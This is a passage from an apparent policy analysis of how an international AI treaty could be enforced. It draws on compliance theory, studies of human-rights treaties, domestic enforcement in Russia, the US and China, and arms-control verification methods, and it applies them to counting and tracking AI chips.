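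The history of the Montreal Protocol partly supports both schools. In 1995 Russia told the other parties that an economic crisis would keep it from ending production of ozone-destroying chemicals on time. This was the kind of lapse Chayes and Chayes had described. The parties responded with money and a new timetable, but they also tied the aid to progress and restricted Russian exports of the chemicals. Russia ended production in 2000. The Soviet biological programme supports only Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, because it was a deliberate violation of a serious promise that nobody could check, and clarification or technical help would not have prevented it.

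For AI, the managerial school is most useful for dealing with lapses. Governments would be answering for private companies whose computing use they may not measure well and whose models sometimes behave in ways nobody intended. A treaty needs an exact definition of a training run, including whether several smaller runs that build on one another count as one. It also needs a forum where a state can explain an anomaly before others retaliate, which would lower f. If Downs, Rocke and Barsoom are right, neither measure would sustain a real limit on frontier development. A cap or waiting period that makes a leading state give up months of progress is among the deepest commitments a state can make, and it would need the detection rates calculated above.

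The two arguments also affect how negotiators should interpret early success. Suppose the United States and China begin by giving notice of large training runs, and both report faithfully for three years. Chayes and Chayes would see habits and working relations forming, on which a deeper agreement could build. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would ask what either side had given up, which might be very little. A more informative trial would be a small limit that changes behavior, such as a short pause that a company would not otherwise have taken, with inspection strict enough to show whether the company observed it.

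## What human-rights treaties show about enforcement at home

Some rules that governments may want for AI concern what a state does inside its borders. A government might promise to make its companies test models for safety, or to limit the use of face recognition and other AI tools against its citizens. Reciprocity does little to enforce such promises, because a breach mostly harms the state's own people.

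Since the 1940s, human-rights treaties have operated with little threat of retaliation between parties. *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (Hathaway 2002) describes the cost of retaliation in this field as "low to nonexistent". If these treaties change behaviour at all, they must do so through something other than fear of the other parties, and an AI treaty could try to copy it. The comparison fits surveillance almost exactly but safety testing only in part, because a badly tested model can also help someone attack people abroad, which gives other states a reason to care.

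### Whether ratifying changes behaviour

Hathaway assembled data on 166 countries over nearly forty years, covering genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and the political representation of women. Countries that had ratified the relevant treaties generally had better ratings than the rest, but wealth or democracy might explain both the ratings and the ratification. After accounting for each country's wealth, political system, wars, population and previous year's rating, Hathaway found that no treaty was reliably associated with better practices across the whole sample, and several were associated with worse ones. Ratification was associated with improvement only among full democracies.

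The evidence that human-rights treaties do harm is weak. Only two of Hathaway's ten tests on worldwide treaties gave a statistically significant result. Both linked treaties to worse behaviour, but neither result stayed significant when Hathaway changed how the model handled fixed differences between countries. A more useful finding for treaty designers is that abusive governments were much less likely to accept optional complaint procedures, even though many had signed the treaties themselves. These procedures let individuals complain under the main civil-rights covenant and let other states complain under the torture convention.

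Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, studied 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They scored repression on a five-point scale covering murder, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment, and counted how many of six core UN treaties each state had ratified. Ratifying more treaties was associated with slightly more repression, while citizens' ties to more international campaigning and professional organisations were associated with less. In their main model, ratifying one more treaty was associated with about the same increase in repression as having ties to 230 fewer organisations, nearly half the average state's total. Guatemala had ratified all six treaties by 1992, and its violations reached an extreme level in 1994 and 1995. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui concluded that ratification gives a government cover for repression, but also gives campaigners a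 promise to hold it to.

Both studies drew heavily on annual reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International, and the people who write such reports have become stricter. Monitors now "look harder for abuse, look in more places for abuse", according to a passage quoted by The Journalist's Resource. A country whose police behaved the same way in 2000 as in 1980 could therefore get a worse score. Governments were ratifying more treaties over the same years, so stricter reporting could make the treaties appear to have worsened human-rights practices. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui tried a version of their model with a separate term for each year, which removes any drift that affects all countries equally. This does not correct for monitors looking hardest at countries that have just ratified, a possibility Hathaway had raised.

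*The Changing Standard of Accountability* (Fariss, 2017) corrects for stricter reporting by letting the standard behind annual human-rights reports shift over time and anchoring it to records of mass killings, which researchers can revise later with fuller evidence. After this correction, treaty ratification was associated with more respect for human rights. The result held under several ways of measuring abuse and building the model.

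Better measurement doesn't correct for which states choose to ratify. Treaties can look effective because governments that already respect rights ratify them without having to change anything, or harmful because repressive governments ratify them for show. Jana von Stein showed in 2005 how much this can matter. Beth Simmons had found that states that promised the International Monetary Fund not to restrict payments for trade restricted them less than other states did. When von Stein accounted for how the signatories had differed beforehand, much of the effect disappeared. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared closely matched signatories and non-signatories and found an effect again.

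Nobody has settled whether higher counts of human-rights abuses reflect worse conduct or closer monitoring, and the same doubt will apply to any early figures from an AI treaty. The parties could reduce it by recording, before they sign, how many models each one tests and how many incidents each one logs, and then keeping the definitions fixed. Otherwise the state that looks hardest for accidents will report the most and appear to be the worst offender.

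### How a promise enters domestic politics

Simmons took the argument further by asking where people would bother to use a treaty. *Reflections on Mobilizing for Human Rights* (Simmons 2012) looks back on the resulting 2009 book. Citizens of stable democracies can pressure their governments but already have most of the rights that treaties protect, while citizens of stable autocracies have every reason to make demands but almost no hope of success. Treaties should therefore matter most in countries whose institutions are still changing and whose rulers are partly accountable. Simmons tested this statistically on a range of rights and added case studies of campaigns against torture in Chile and Israel and for women's rights in Japan and Colombia. The gains appeared mainly where the theory predicted.

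Hathaway's gains were in full democracies, so the two studies disagree about where treaties help most. Neither found them in settled dictatorships.

Simmons describes several ways a treaty can change behaviour. One is through the courts, and Geoff Dancy and Kathryn Sikkink found that countries with more specific treaty commitments have more human-rights litigation at home. Another is through legislatures and constitution-writers. Simmons, Zachary Elkins and Tom Ginsburg found that countries that had ratified the civil-rights covenant wrote new constitutions much closer to it than their old ones, and that a right protected in both the covenant and the constitution was more likely to be respected in practice.

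Public opinion may also help enforce treaties at home. Simmons asked people in the United States and Colombia whether their country should restrict psychological abuse of detainees even if this somewhat hindered intelligence-gathering. A random half also read that a treaty their country had ratified outlaws such abuse. In the United States, 67 per cent of that half said yes, against 56 per cent of the others. In Colombia, the figures were 50 and 37 per cent. The respondents were students, academics and people at international-relations conferences, who probably care more about treaties than most voters.

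Foreign rewards seem to play little part in why governments ratify human-rights treaties. Richard Nielsen and Simmons found virtually no sign that ratifying two of the main treaties brought a country more aid, trade or investment. They also found no mention of ratifications in 3,625 State Department press briefings. These findings weaken Hathaway's suggestion that governments ratify partly for such rewards, although a government may still sign to please its own public.

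Joel Trachtman objected that a treaty is redundant for a state that intends to respect rights and irrelevant for one that does not. Simmons replied that redundancy is useful, because a second source of the same rule gives campaigners another forum when the first one fails. This reply is convincing where there is a forum, but it does little to answer the objection for the three states that matter most for AI, because each has kept the treaties out of its own courts.

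### Russia, the United States and China

Russia accepted the jurisdiction of the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg in 1998, and for years it partly complied with the Court's judgments. According to Vaughan's *How to ensure the implementation of judgments*, a September 2026 report for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, Russia generally paid the compensation that the Court ordered, except in cases about conflicts outside its borders and in the Yukos oil company case. It almost never changed the laws and practices that had caused the violations.

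Domestic courts could also obey a judgment while defeating its purpose. In 2016, the Strasbourg court ruled that the conviction of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny had been politically motivated, and Russia's Supreme Court then overturned the verdict. A court in Kirov retried Navalny and convicted him again in 2017, as The Insider's *ECHR refuses to examine 879 cases against Russia* (2026) recounts.

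A law of December 2015 let Russia's Constitutional Court declare an international human-rights judgment unenforceable if it conflicted with the Russian constitution. The court applied the law in 2016 to a judgment on prisoners' right to vote, and in January 2017 to the award for the former shareholders of Yukos.

The Council of Europe expelled Russia on 16 March 2022, three weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A Russian law that took effect in June ruled out enforcing any judgment that had become final after 15 March and allowed payment of older awards only until 1 January 2023, in roubles and into Russian bank accounts. Russia is still legally bound to carry out judgments on events up to 16 September 2022, when it ceased to be a party to the European Convention on Human Rights. Vaughan puts the unpaid compensation at about €3.39 billion with interest, including €2.7 billion for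 Yukos. EJIL: Talk!'s *Opening the Door to Collective Enforcement* (2026) counts more than 1,700 unpaid judgments and more than 50,000 victims.

The Committee of Ministers, the body of governments that supervises compliance with the Court's judgments, adopted 63 decisions on Russian cases between March 2022 and December 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *Russian Federation*. The Committee saw no indication in that time that Russia had done anything to carry out the judgments.

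On 3 September 2026 the Court gave up on its remaining cases about events inside Russia and struck out 879 applications. Vaipan (2026) estimated in *The ECHR Has Abandoned Russians Who Are Victims of Their Own Government* that they came from more than 1,500 people and organisations. The Court kept about 5,700 applications about Russia's conduct in Ukraine, Georgia and other territory outside its borders. Even the strongest human-rights court in the world has thus moved closer to reciprocity, pursuing cases in which a state harmed people outside its own borders.

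European and allied governments have immobilised about €260 billion of Russian central bank assets. A committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly proposed a fund that would use such assets to pay what the European Court of Human Rights awards Ukraine in its inter-state cases, and an amendment extended the proposal to awards in every case against Russia. The Assembly can only recommend this, and the rule that shields a state's property from foreign courts is a serious obstacle.

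The United States has never accepted a human-rights court of this kind, and it also prevents its own courts from enforcing the UN treaties directly. When the United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, the Senate attached a declaration that the main articles are not self-executing, which means nobody can rely on them in an American court until Congress turns them into a statute. Congress has not done so. The Senate made a similar declaration for the torture convention, and narrowed that treaty's ban on cruel and degrading treatment to what the US Constitution already forbade.

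The Supreme Court applied the same principle to a judgment of the International Court of Justice in *Medellín v. Texas* in 2008. Mexico had won the judgment, which required the United States to review the cases of Mexicans on death row, but the justices held that it did not bind Texas without an act of Congress. Texas executed José Medellín that August. Similarly, if the United States signed an AI treaty, campaigners would have little to use in court unless Congress passed a law to implement it.

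China ratified the torture convention in 1988, and Hathaway later listed it among the ratifiers with documented abuses of their own citizens. It signed the civil-rights covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it, and it does not accept individual complaints under any UN human-rights treaty. Outside review of its conduct under these treaties therefore relies on reporting. Each treaty has a committee of independent experts, known as a treaty body, which questions officials every few years and publishes its conclusions.

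At China's review by the UN committee on racial discrimination in August 2018, a member raised reports that the authorities were holding as many as a million Uyghurs in camps. The delegation denied it, but by October officials were publicly defending the sites as vocational training centres. The committee's questions, along with press reports and satellite images, probably helped to force officials to admit that the sites existed, but did not get the camps closed. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating a UN report that had found possible crimes against humanity in Xinjiang.

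UN members also review one another's human-rights records through the Universal Periodic Review. At China's review in January 2024, so many governments wanted to speak that each had 45 seconds, and many used the time for praise. China was free to choose which recommendations to accept, and it accepted 290 of 428. The United States did not attend its own review in November 2025.

### Writing domestic enforcement into an AI treaty

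Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises a review of 224 studies, which found that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. In the other fields, enforcement mechanisms were the design choice most likely to help. Rules on a state's own conduct have to be enforced mostly at home, so the treaty must specify what each party will set up domestically to enforce them.

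Enforcement at home starts with a national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires each party to make the banned conduct a crime for people under its authority and to set up a national body to deal with inspectors. The United States ratified the convention in April 1997, but Congress passed the implementing act only in October 1998, and the act let the president refuse an inspection on national-security grounds. An AI treaty could avoid such a delay by taking effect only once each major party has its law in force, and could limit exceptions by setting out the minimum text of that law in an annex.

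The law needs a regulator that can enter a laboratory and demand its records, and penalties large enough to change a company's plans. A rich company can treat a fine as a business cost, so paying one is weak evidence of compliance, as Russia's payments were. Each government would give better evidence by reporting what the company changed afterward.

Peer review can examine whether a state's regulator does its job, as long as that state does not control the result. The working group that monitors the OECD's 1997 convention against bribing foreign officials sends examiners to each country, where they meet lawyers, journalists and campaigners as well as officials. The country under review cannot veto their report. The UN's peer review of human rights, in which states comment in 45-second speeches, is a poor model by comparison.

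Breaches of AI rules happen inside companies, and a few employees may be the only witnesses, so whistleblower protection deserves particular care. California's frontier AI law of September 2025 protects certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, requires large developers to offer an anonymous channel, and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. A treaty could require similar protections in every member country and extend them to contractors and government laboratories. It would also have to legalize reports to the treaty's own staff, since telling a foreign official could otherwise count as espionage. The physicist Joseph Rotblat proposed such a rule in the early 1990s for a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons, but the nuclear powers have never adopted it. Under his proposal, every party would pass laws giving citizens the right and the duty to report violations to an international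 authority.

These measures work only if someone independent enforces the law. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus, and the authorities withdrew the reprimand only after his death had caused public anger. The treaty therefore needs a substitute for each domestic check that a party lacks.

| Requirement | What supports it where courts and press are independent | Substitute where they are not |
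|---|---|---|
| National law | Citizens and rival companies can sue | Foreign inspectors compare a sample of companies with the law |
| Regulator | Parliament, auditors and reporters question it | Foreign counterparts join some of its visits |
| Penalties | Published judgments show who paid and why | The parties exchange case files in confidence |
| Whistleblower protection | Judges can reverse a dismissal | Insiders can reach the treaty's staff directly, and other parties offer refuge |

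China would probably resist all the substitutes, and would reject any clause that labelled its courts as inferior. Drafters could avoid grading anyone's institutions by applying the same inspections to every party. The offer of refuge would be the hardest to agree on, because Beijing would see it as an invitation to defect, so it may have to remain a policy of individual states.

### Open and closed societies

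A fair criticism of this approach is that it binds open societies more than closed ones. An American laboratory that broke a testing rule would face lawsuits, leaks and reporters, while a Chinese state laboratory might face none. The studies support this criticism, since none found that treaties reliably restrain stable autocracies.

Because leaks and lawsuits expose breaches more readily in open states, a treaty could deter an open state but not a closed one. Suppose two states would each comply only if the chance of catching a cheat were at least one third per period, and inspectors alone have a 20 per cent chance of catching a breach in either state. In the open state, leaks and lawsuits add an independent 25 per cent chance, which raises the total to 1 − 0.8 × 0.75, or 40 per cent. The closed state's total stays at 20 per cent, so the treaty deters only the open state. Weakening domestic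 enforcement in the open state would not help. The negotiators would have to improve inspection until inspectors alone had a one-third chance of catching a breach, and accept that the open state would be watched more closely than necessary.

Two facts reduce the imbalance. Open societies also find ways to avoid enforcing treaties at home, as the US Senate's declarations show. Closed governments can be severe with private companies when it suits them. In July 2022 China's internet regulator fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan, or $1.2 billion, for breaking data laws, without needing an independent court. If Beijing wants its companies to test models for dangerous abilities, it can probably compel them as effectively as Washington can.

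Domestic enforcement is unreliable when the government itself orders the breach. No domestic regulator would stop a Chinese military laboratory from skipping a test, or China's security services from using AI to track dissidents. An agreement can therefore rely largely on national regulators to enforce testing rules for companies, but it needs foreign inspectors for state laboratories.

A ban on AI surveillance of a state's own citizens fits neither arrangement, because foreign inspectors are even less likely to get access to a police database than to a laboratory. The ban seems better suited to the Council of Europe's AI convention, whose members mostly have courts that could apply it, than to a treaty that must keep the United States, China and Russia as members.

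The case for including a promise on surveillance anyway rests on the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the Soviet Union accepted human-rights language as part of a political bargain over European borders, with no intention of honouring it. Dissidents in Moscow set up a group to monitor compliance the following year. The authorities jailed many of its members, but the promise gave campaigners in Eastern Europe something to cite for the next decade. The Final Act was not a binding treaty, so Soviet violations gave nobody a legal ground to suspend an arms-control agreement. Negotiators could likewise put the surveillance promise in a separate, non-binding declaration, so that breaking it would not release anyone from the limits on frontier AI.

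## Counting and locating AI chips and data centres

A limit on training compute means little unless the other parties know roughly how many AI chips a state has and where it keeps them. Chips are easier to count than models because anyone can copy a model, while chips are physical objects that only a few factories can make and that draw power whenever they run. Strategic arms control is the obvious source of methods, since the United States and Russia spent about fifty years counting each other's missiles.

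### How two rivals counted missiles

Soviet objections to inspections on Soviet soil had held up earlier agreements, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), so the US-Soviet arms agreements of the early 1970s relied on national technical means, which are satellites, seismographs and other intelligence that a state uses without entering the other's territory. In Article V of the 1972 agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), as published by the Federation of American Scientists, each side promised not to interfere with the other's national technical means or use deliberate concealment against them. Neither had to change its ordinary building practices, so a roof built to keep out rain remained legal. In SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979 but never ratified, the Soviet Union for the first time gave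 agreed figures for its own strategic forces.

The START I treaty of 1991 allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year and put American monitors permanently outside the Russian missile plant at Votkinsk. Its successor, New START, cut the number of inspections to 18 a year for each side, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* (2010) explains why this was a smaller loss than it appears. Ten of the 18 combined two of the older kinds of inspection in one visit, and the number of Russian sites had fallen from about 70 to 35. The permanent monitoring at Votkinsk did end, because Russia refused to have the monitors back.

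The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes how the treaty combined several sources of information. Twice a year each side declared its missiles, launchers, warheads and bases. Every missile and bomber carried a unique identifier. Russia had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left Votkinsk, so that the United States could watch for it by satellite. An inspection team could pick one missile at short notice and count its warheads, which the host could cover as long as the inspectors could still see how many there were.

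The United States and Russia both used their New START inspection rights in full. *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, a 2012 State Department release, records that each carried out all 18 of its inspections in 2011. By 1 February 2023 the two sides had conducted 328 inspections and exchanged 25,449 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023). The pandemic halted inspections in March 2020, so the 328 took place over about nine years, or 36 a year, the maximum for the two sides together. Notifications averaged roughly 2,100 a year and continued at nearly the same pace without inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty* put the count at 17,516 in spring 2019, which implies about 2,000 a year from then until 2023.

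Without inspections under New START, the United States could use satellites and other intelligence to rule out a large Russian breach, but not a small one. In its last declaration, in September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads against a limit of 1,550. It suspended the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. In January 2025 the State Department had high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale during 2024, but thought it might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*.

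Several of these practices would suit chips. States can declare them, give each a serial number, announce shipments, and let inspectors count them in their racks without seeing any software. They could also promise not to disguise power lines or cooling equipment. But chips would be harder to track than missiles in other respects. Unlike a missile, which belongs to an army, has no civilian use and needs a silo, submarine or large truck, an AI chip is small enough to carry, belongs to a private company, and might be one of millions. Most of the plants that make the most advanced chips are in Taiwan, which would not be a party to a treaty between the United States, China and Russia, so the equivalent of the Votkinsk notice would have to come from someone else.

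### How many chips a forbidden run needs

How small a breach matters depends on how much computing the forbidden activity takes. The number of chips needed for a training run is

chips = total operations ÷ (useful operations per second per chip × seconds).

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip launched in 2022, can do about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data and for each other, so it is reasonable to assume that they achieve 40 per cent of that rate, or 4 × 10^14. A run of 10^26 FLOP completed in 90 days (7.8 million seconds) therefore needs about 32,000 chips. Each chip draws 0.7 kilowatts, or about 1.3 with its share of the server and network, and about 1.4 with cooling. The whole run therefore needs about 45 megawatts. A run of 10^24 FLOP in the same time needs about 320 chips and under half a megawatt.

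The same assumptions give different answers for Nvidia's earlier and later chips.

| Chip | Useful operations per second | Power per chip, with server and cooling | 10^26 FLOP in 90 days | 10^24 FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 1.25 × 10^14 | 0.9 kW | 103,000 chips, 93 MW | 1,030 chips, 0.9 MW |
| H100 (2022) | 4 × 10^14 | 1.4 kW | 32,000 chips, 45 MW | 320 chips, 0.45 MW |
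| B200 (2024) | 10^15 | 2 kW | 13,000 chips, 26 MW | 130 chips, 0.26 MW |

These figures are accurate to within perhaps a factor of two. Recent chips run about twice as fast on less precise 8-bit numbers, so a treaty that limits operations would have to define what counts as one. A violator can also use fewer chips for longer. Spread over a year instead of 90 days, the 10^26-operation run needs about 8,000 H100s and 11 megawatts, which is one more reason to inspect often.

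The two runs differ so much in scale that they pose very different problems for an inspector. The larger run would draw 45 megawatts, about what 37,000 American homes use, and its chips would cost over a billion dollars, assuming $40,000 each including their share of the servers. The smaller run needs forty servers, which fit in one room.

### Five steps from a declaration to a signal

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to check compliance, sorted by how much cooperation each needs. Some, such as satellite imagery, work from outside the country, some require the suspected state to grant access, and some depend on rules about the hardware itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends that states mainly track chips through their whole life rather than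 search for secret data centres. It assumes a state willing to spend billions on cheating, which is the right assumption for a treaty among major powers. Scher and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of more powerful AI.

| Step | What it catches | What it misses | Cost | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
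| Declare chips and sites | Careless owners, and any later find that contradicts the list | Whatever a government chooses to leave out | Mostly staff time | Under a year to set up |
| Match the list to production and sales | New chips that vanish between factory and data centre | Chips sold before the records began, and a state's own hidden factories | Access to the books of makers and resellers | Good for new chips, poor for old ones |
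| Look from outside | Sites drawing tens of megawatts | Small sites, and AI chips inside ordinary data centres | Analysts' time, since the satellites exist | Ready |
| Inspect | Missing, extra or swapped chips at known sites | Sites that nobody has found | Inspectors, cameras and, above all, political consent | Technically ready, but no state has agreed to it |
| Have chips report their location | Chips that cross a border | Chips that are switched off, or whose secret key someone has copied | Low for software, high for tamper-proof hardware | Usable against smugglers, not against a state |

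**Declarations and sales records.** A declaration is of little use alone, but later discoveries can be checked against it. If satellite images show a large undeclared AI data centre, the owner state has to explain it. Scher and Thiergart propose a registry in which every owner records how many chips it has and where, and updates the entry when it sells or moves them.

Inspectors can check the registry against production figures. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that make cutting-edge AI chips. If inspectors know how many chips left those plants, they can subtract the chips that owners have declared and those that owners have proved were scrapped. Any remaining chips are missing. Nuclear inspectors do the same with uranium and plutonium, and call the difference material unaccounted for. But if the world has 10 million AI chips and the records are accurate to within 1 per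 cent, the uncertainty is 100,000 chips, enough for three simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP on H100s. For existing chips, 1 per cent is optimistic, because Scher and Thiergart know of nobody who has tracked them centrally. For new chips it may be realistic, provided that the makers cooperate and China declares what its own factories produce.

**Looking from outside.** A data centre with tens of thousands of AI chips needs large chillers, backup generators and a substation, and takes many months to build. Satellites can photograph the equipment and the construction, and grid records can confirm the load. Scher and Thiergart think this may work for sites of more than 50,000 AI chips, or about 70 megawatts by the arithmetic above, but that smaller sites could evade it too easily. Only a small fraction of the world's tens of thousands of data centres hold AI chips, and from above a hall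 full of H100s looks much like a hall full of ordinary servers. A factory can also use 45 megawatts without arousing suspicion. Satellites may therefore expose a secret programme that is larger than it needs to be, but they could miss a careful one.

**Inspections.** Inspectors then have to visit the data centres. MIRI's *Summary* of the survey, from March 2026, compares these visits to those under START. In MIRI's view, states could begin almost at once with existing technology. Inspectors would count chips, look for signs of tampering, and leave cameras to monitor the sites between visits.

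Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of counting them all. If a fraction m of the declared chips is missing and an inspector checks n serial numbers chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − m)^n. Suppose a site declares 32,000 chips and the owner has secretly moved 320 of them, enough for a training run of 10^24 FLOP. Then m is 1 per cent, and about 300 random checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding one. A small team could do that in a few days. The visit would have to come at short notice, because otherwise the owner could borrow 320 chips from another site to replace the missing ones.

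The number of visits also depends on the chance of detection needed to deter cheating, which was 28 per cent a quarter in the earlier example of an impatient state. If one of 100 declared sites is breaking the rules and inspectors always recognise a breach when they see it, this takes 28 random visits a quarter, or 112 a year, six times as many as New START allowed each side. That is not expensive by the industry's standards. The International Atomic Energy Agency spends somewhat over €150 million a year inspecting the world's civil nuclear sites, about an eighth of the cost of the chips for one large run. The main drawback is having to let a rival's officials into commercial and military buildings. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* sensibly suggests inspecting only the largest clusters and designing the visits to protect trade secrets, but smaller clusters would then go uninspected.

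### Chips that report where they are

Checking chips' locations remotely would reduce the need for visits. A server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A cheat can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot make the reply arrive sooner than physics permits. Using several servers in different cities narrows the location, usually to a country or region.

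The weak point of location checks is the chip's key, because anyone who extracts it can put it in another machine in an approved city and have that machine answer while the chip is used elsewhere. Some chips, including the H100, already hold such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it would be safe from a state that physically possesses the chip. In 2024 they expected chips that protect the key better to take at least two years, partly because each side would want assurance that the other had not built in a back door. As a faster option, they proposed adding a small secure processor to existing chips, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. This might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and fit. MIRI's 2026 summary still lists better tamper-proofing as work to be done.

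American lawmakers want location checks for a narrower purpose, to stop smuggling. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for exported advanced AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, lists the options as inspections of facilities, statements by companies, and signals from the chips. The act is not yet law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills that lawmakers want in the annual defence package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) includes the Chip Security Act among the three bills Scott cleared.

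The bill's text leaves room for weak checks. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the version a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be random or at short notice. Rehman disclaims any legal training, but the objection is sound, and START's negotiators insisted on short notice for the same reason. The department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement and could choose which mechanism counts, so it might never require a signal from the chip.

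Opinions on whether the signal is feasible depend partly on whom one asks. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a physicist in Congress who co-sponsors the act, says Nvidia's own staff told him in technical discussions, though never in writing, that of course they could do it. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed with Foster that the technology was readily available and largely built into Nvidia's chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says prototypes already run on H100s, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites a report that Alphabet already tracks its own AI chips in a similar way. Most of this evidence concerns chips whose owners want to know where they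 are, or at least aren't trying very hard to fool the system, so it is of little help in judging whether the signal would work on a chip in a government laboratory with a team of engineers trying to defeat it.

Nvidia has taken some steps on its own. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software that lets customers track their chips across data centres and can indicate which country a chip is in. On 30 November 2026, Dille (2026) reported a wider set of measures in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*. According to Faisal, one of them will require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out Nvidia chips to adopt the software, which can support audits by the US government.

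These measures respond to chip smuggling, the exact scale of which is unknown. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December 2026 that smugglers bring computers containing Nvidia chips into China. Grunewald and Fist (2025), writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending China servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news agency relaying NBC. If the charge is right and all the money was spent on chips at $40,000 each, this one case involved over 60,000 chips, twice the number needed for a 10^26 run. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control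 battleground* attributes the smuggling to supply chains that span many countries and companies, and to an enforcement bureau with very few staff.

Smugglers can move tens of thousands of AI chips without the maker or the American government stopping them, even though both have records of the original sale. Under a treaty, Beijing might have trouble declaring any chips that reached China this way, since their owners have good reason to hide them from everybody. The treaty could offer an amnesty for smuggled chips that owners register by a certain date. The United States would dislike rewarding the buyers, but it would learn where the registered chips are.

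A treaty also couldn't simply adopt American tracking, which would cover chips that American firms export but not chips in the United States or those that Huawei makes in China. Beijing is suspicious of it too. In July 2025, after American lawmakers had called for location features, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in a chip made for the Chinese market. Both governments would have to examine the design, and the servers that time the replies would have to be owned jointly or by a third party. Even accurate tracking would not show who is using a chip, since a company in Beijing can rent chips in Malaysia.

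### Thresholds that shrink

All of this assumes that inspectors know how much computing to look for, and better algorithms keep lowering that amount. If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a model that takes C operations to train today will take C ÷ g^t after t years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that g is about six. Older estimates for language models were closer to three. The table starts from a model that needs 10^26 FLOP now and assumes training on H100s for 90 days.

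| Years from now | FLOP needed if g = 3 | Chips | FLOP needed if g = 6 | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10,700 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1,200 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 |

At the faster rate, a run that takes a billion dollars' worth of chips today would fit in a single room in under three years.

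Evidence from Anthropic suggests that the fixed training-compute thresholds now in use are already too high. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. California's frontier AI law uses a threshold of 10^26, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked. A treaty with the same threshold would miss most of the Claude models released that year. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25, which would cover more of them today but fewer models each year.

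Lowering the threshold on a schedule, for instance to a sixth of its value every year, brings in more and more owners who have nothing to do with frontier AI. A threshold of 10^26 covers a few dozen sites, while one of 10^24 also covers universities, hospitals and small companies, and a registry of all of them will have more errors.

Negotiators could also limit, or at least track, the total stock of chips, regardless of how much compute any single training run uses. Kaplan's statement supports this too, because it calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research even though algorithms have driven most of the recent gains in ability. Developers need chips to run the experiments that find better algorithms. A treaty that restrained those experiments might therefore keep its thresholds from becoming outdated as quickly, but nobody has tested how much difference this would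 make, and violators could still use ideas that are already public.

### Hidden, old and scattered chips

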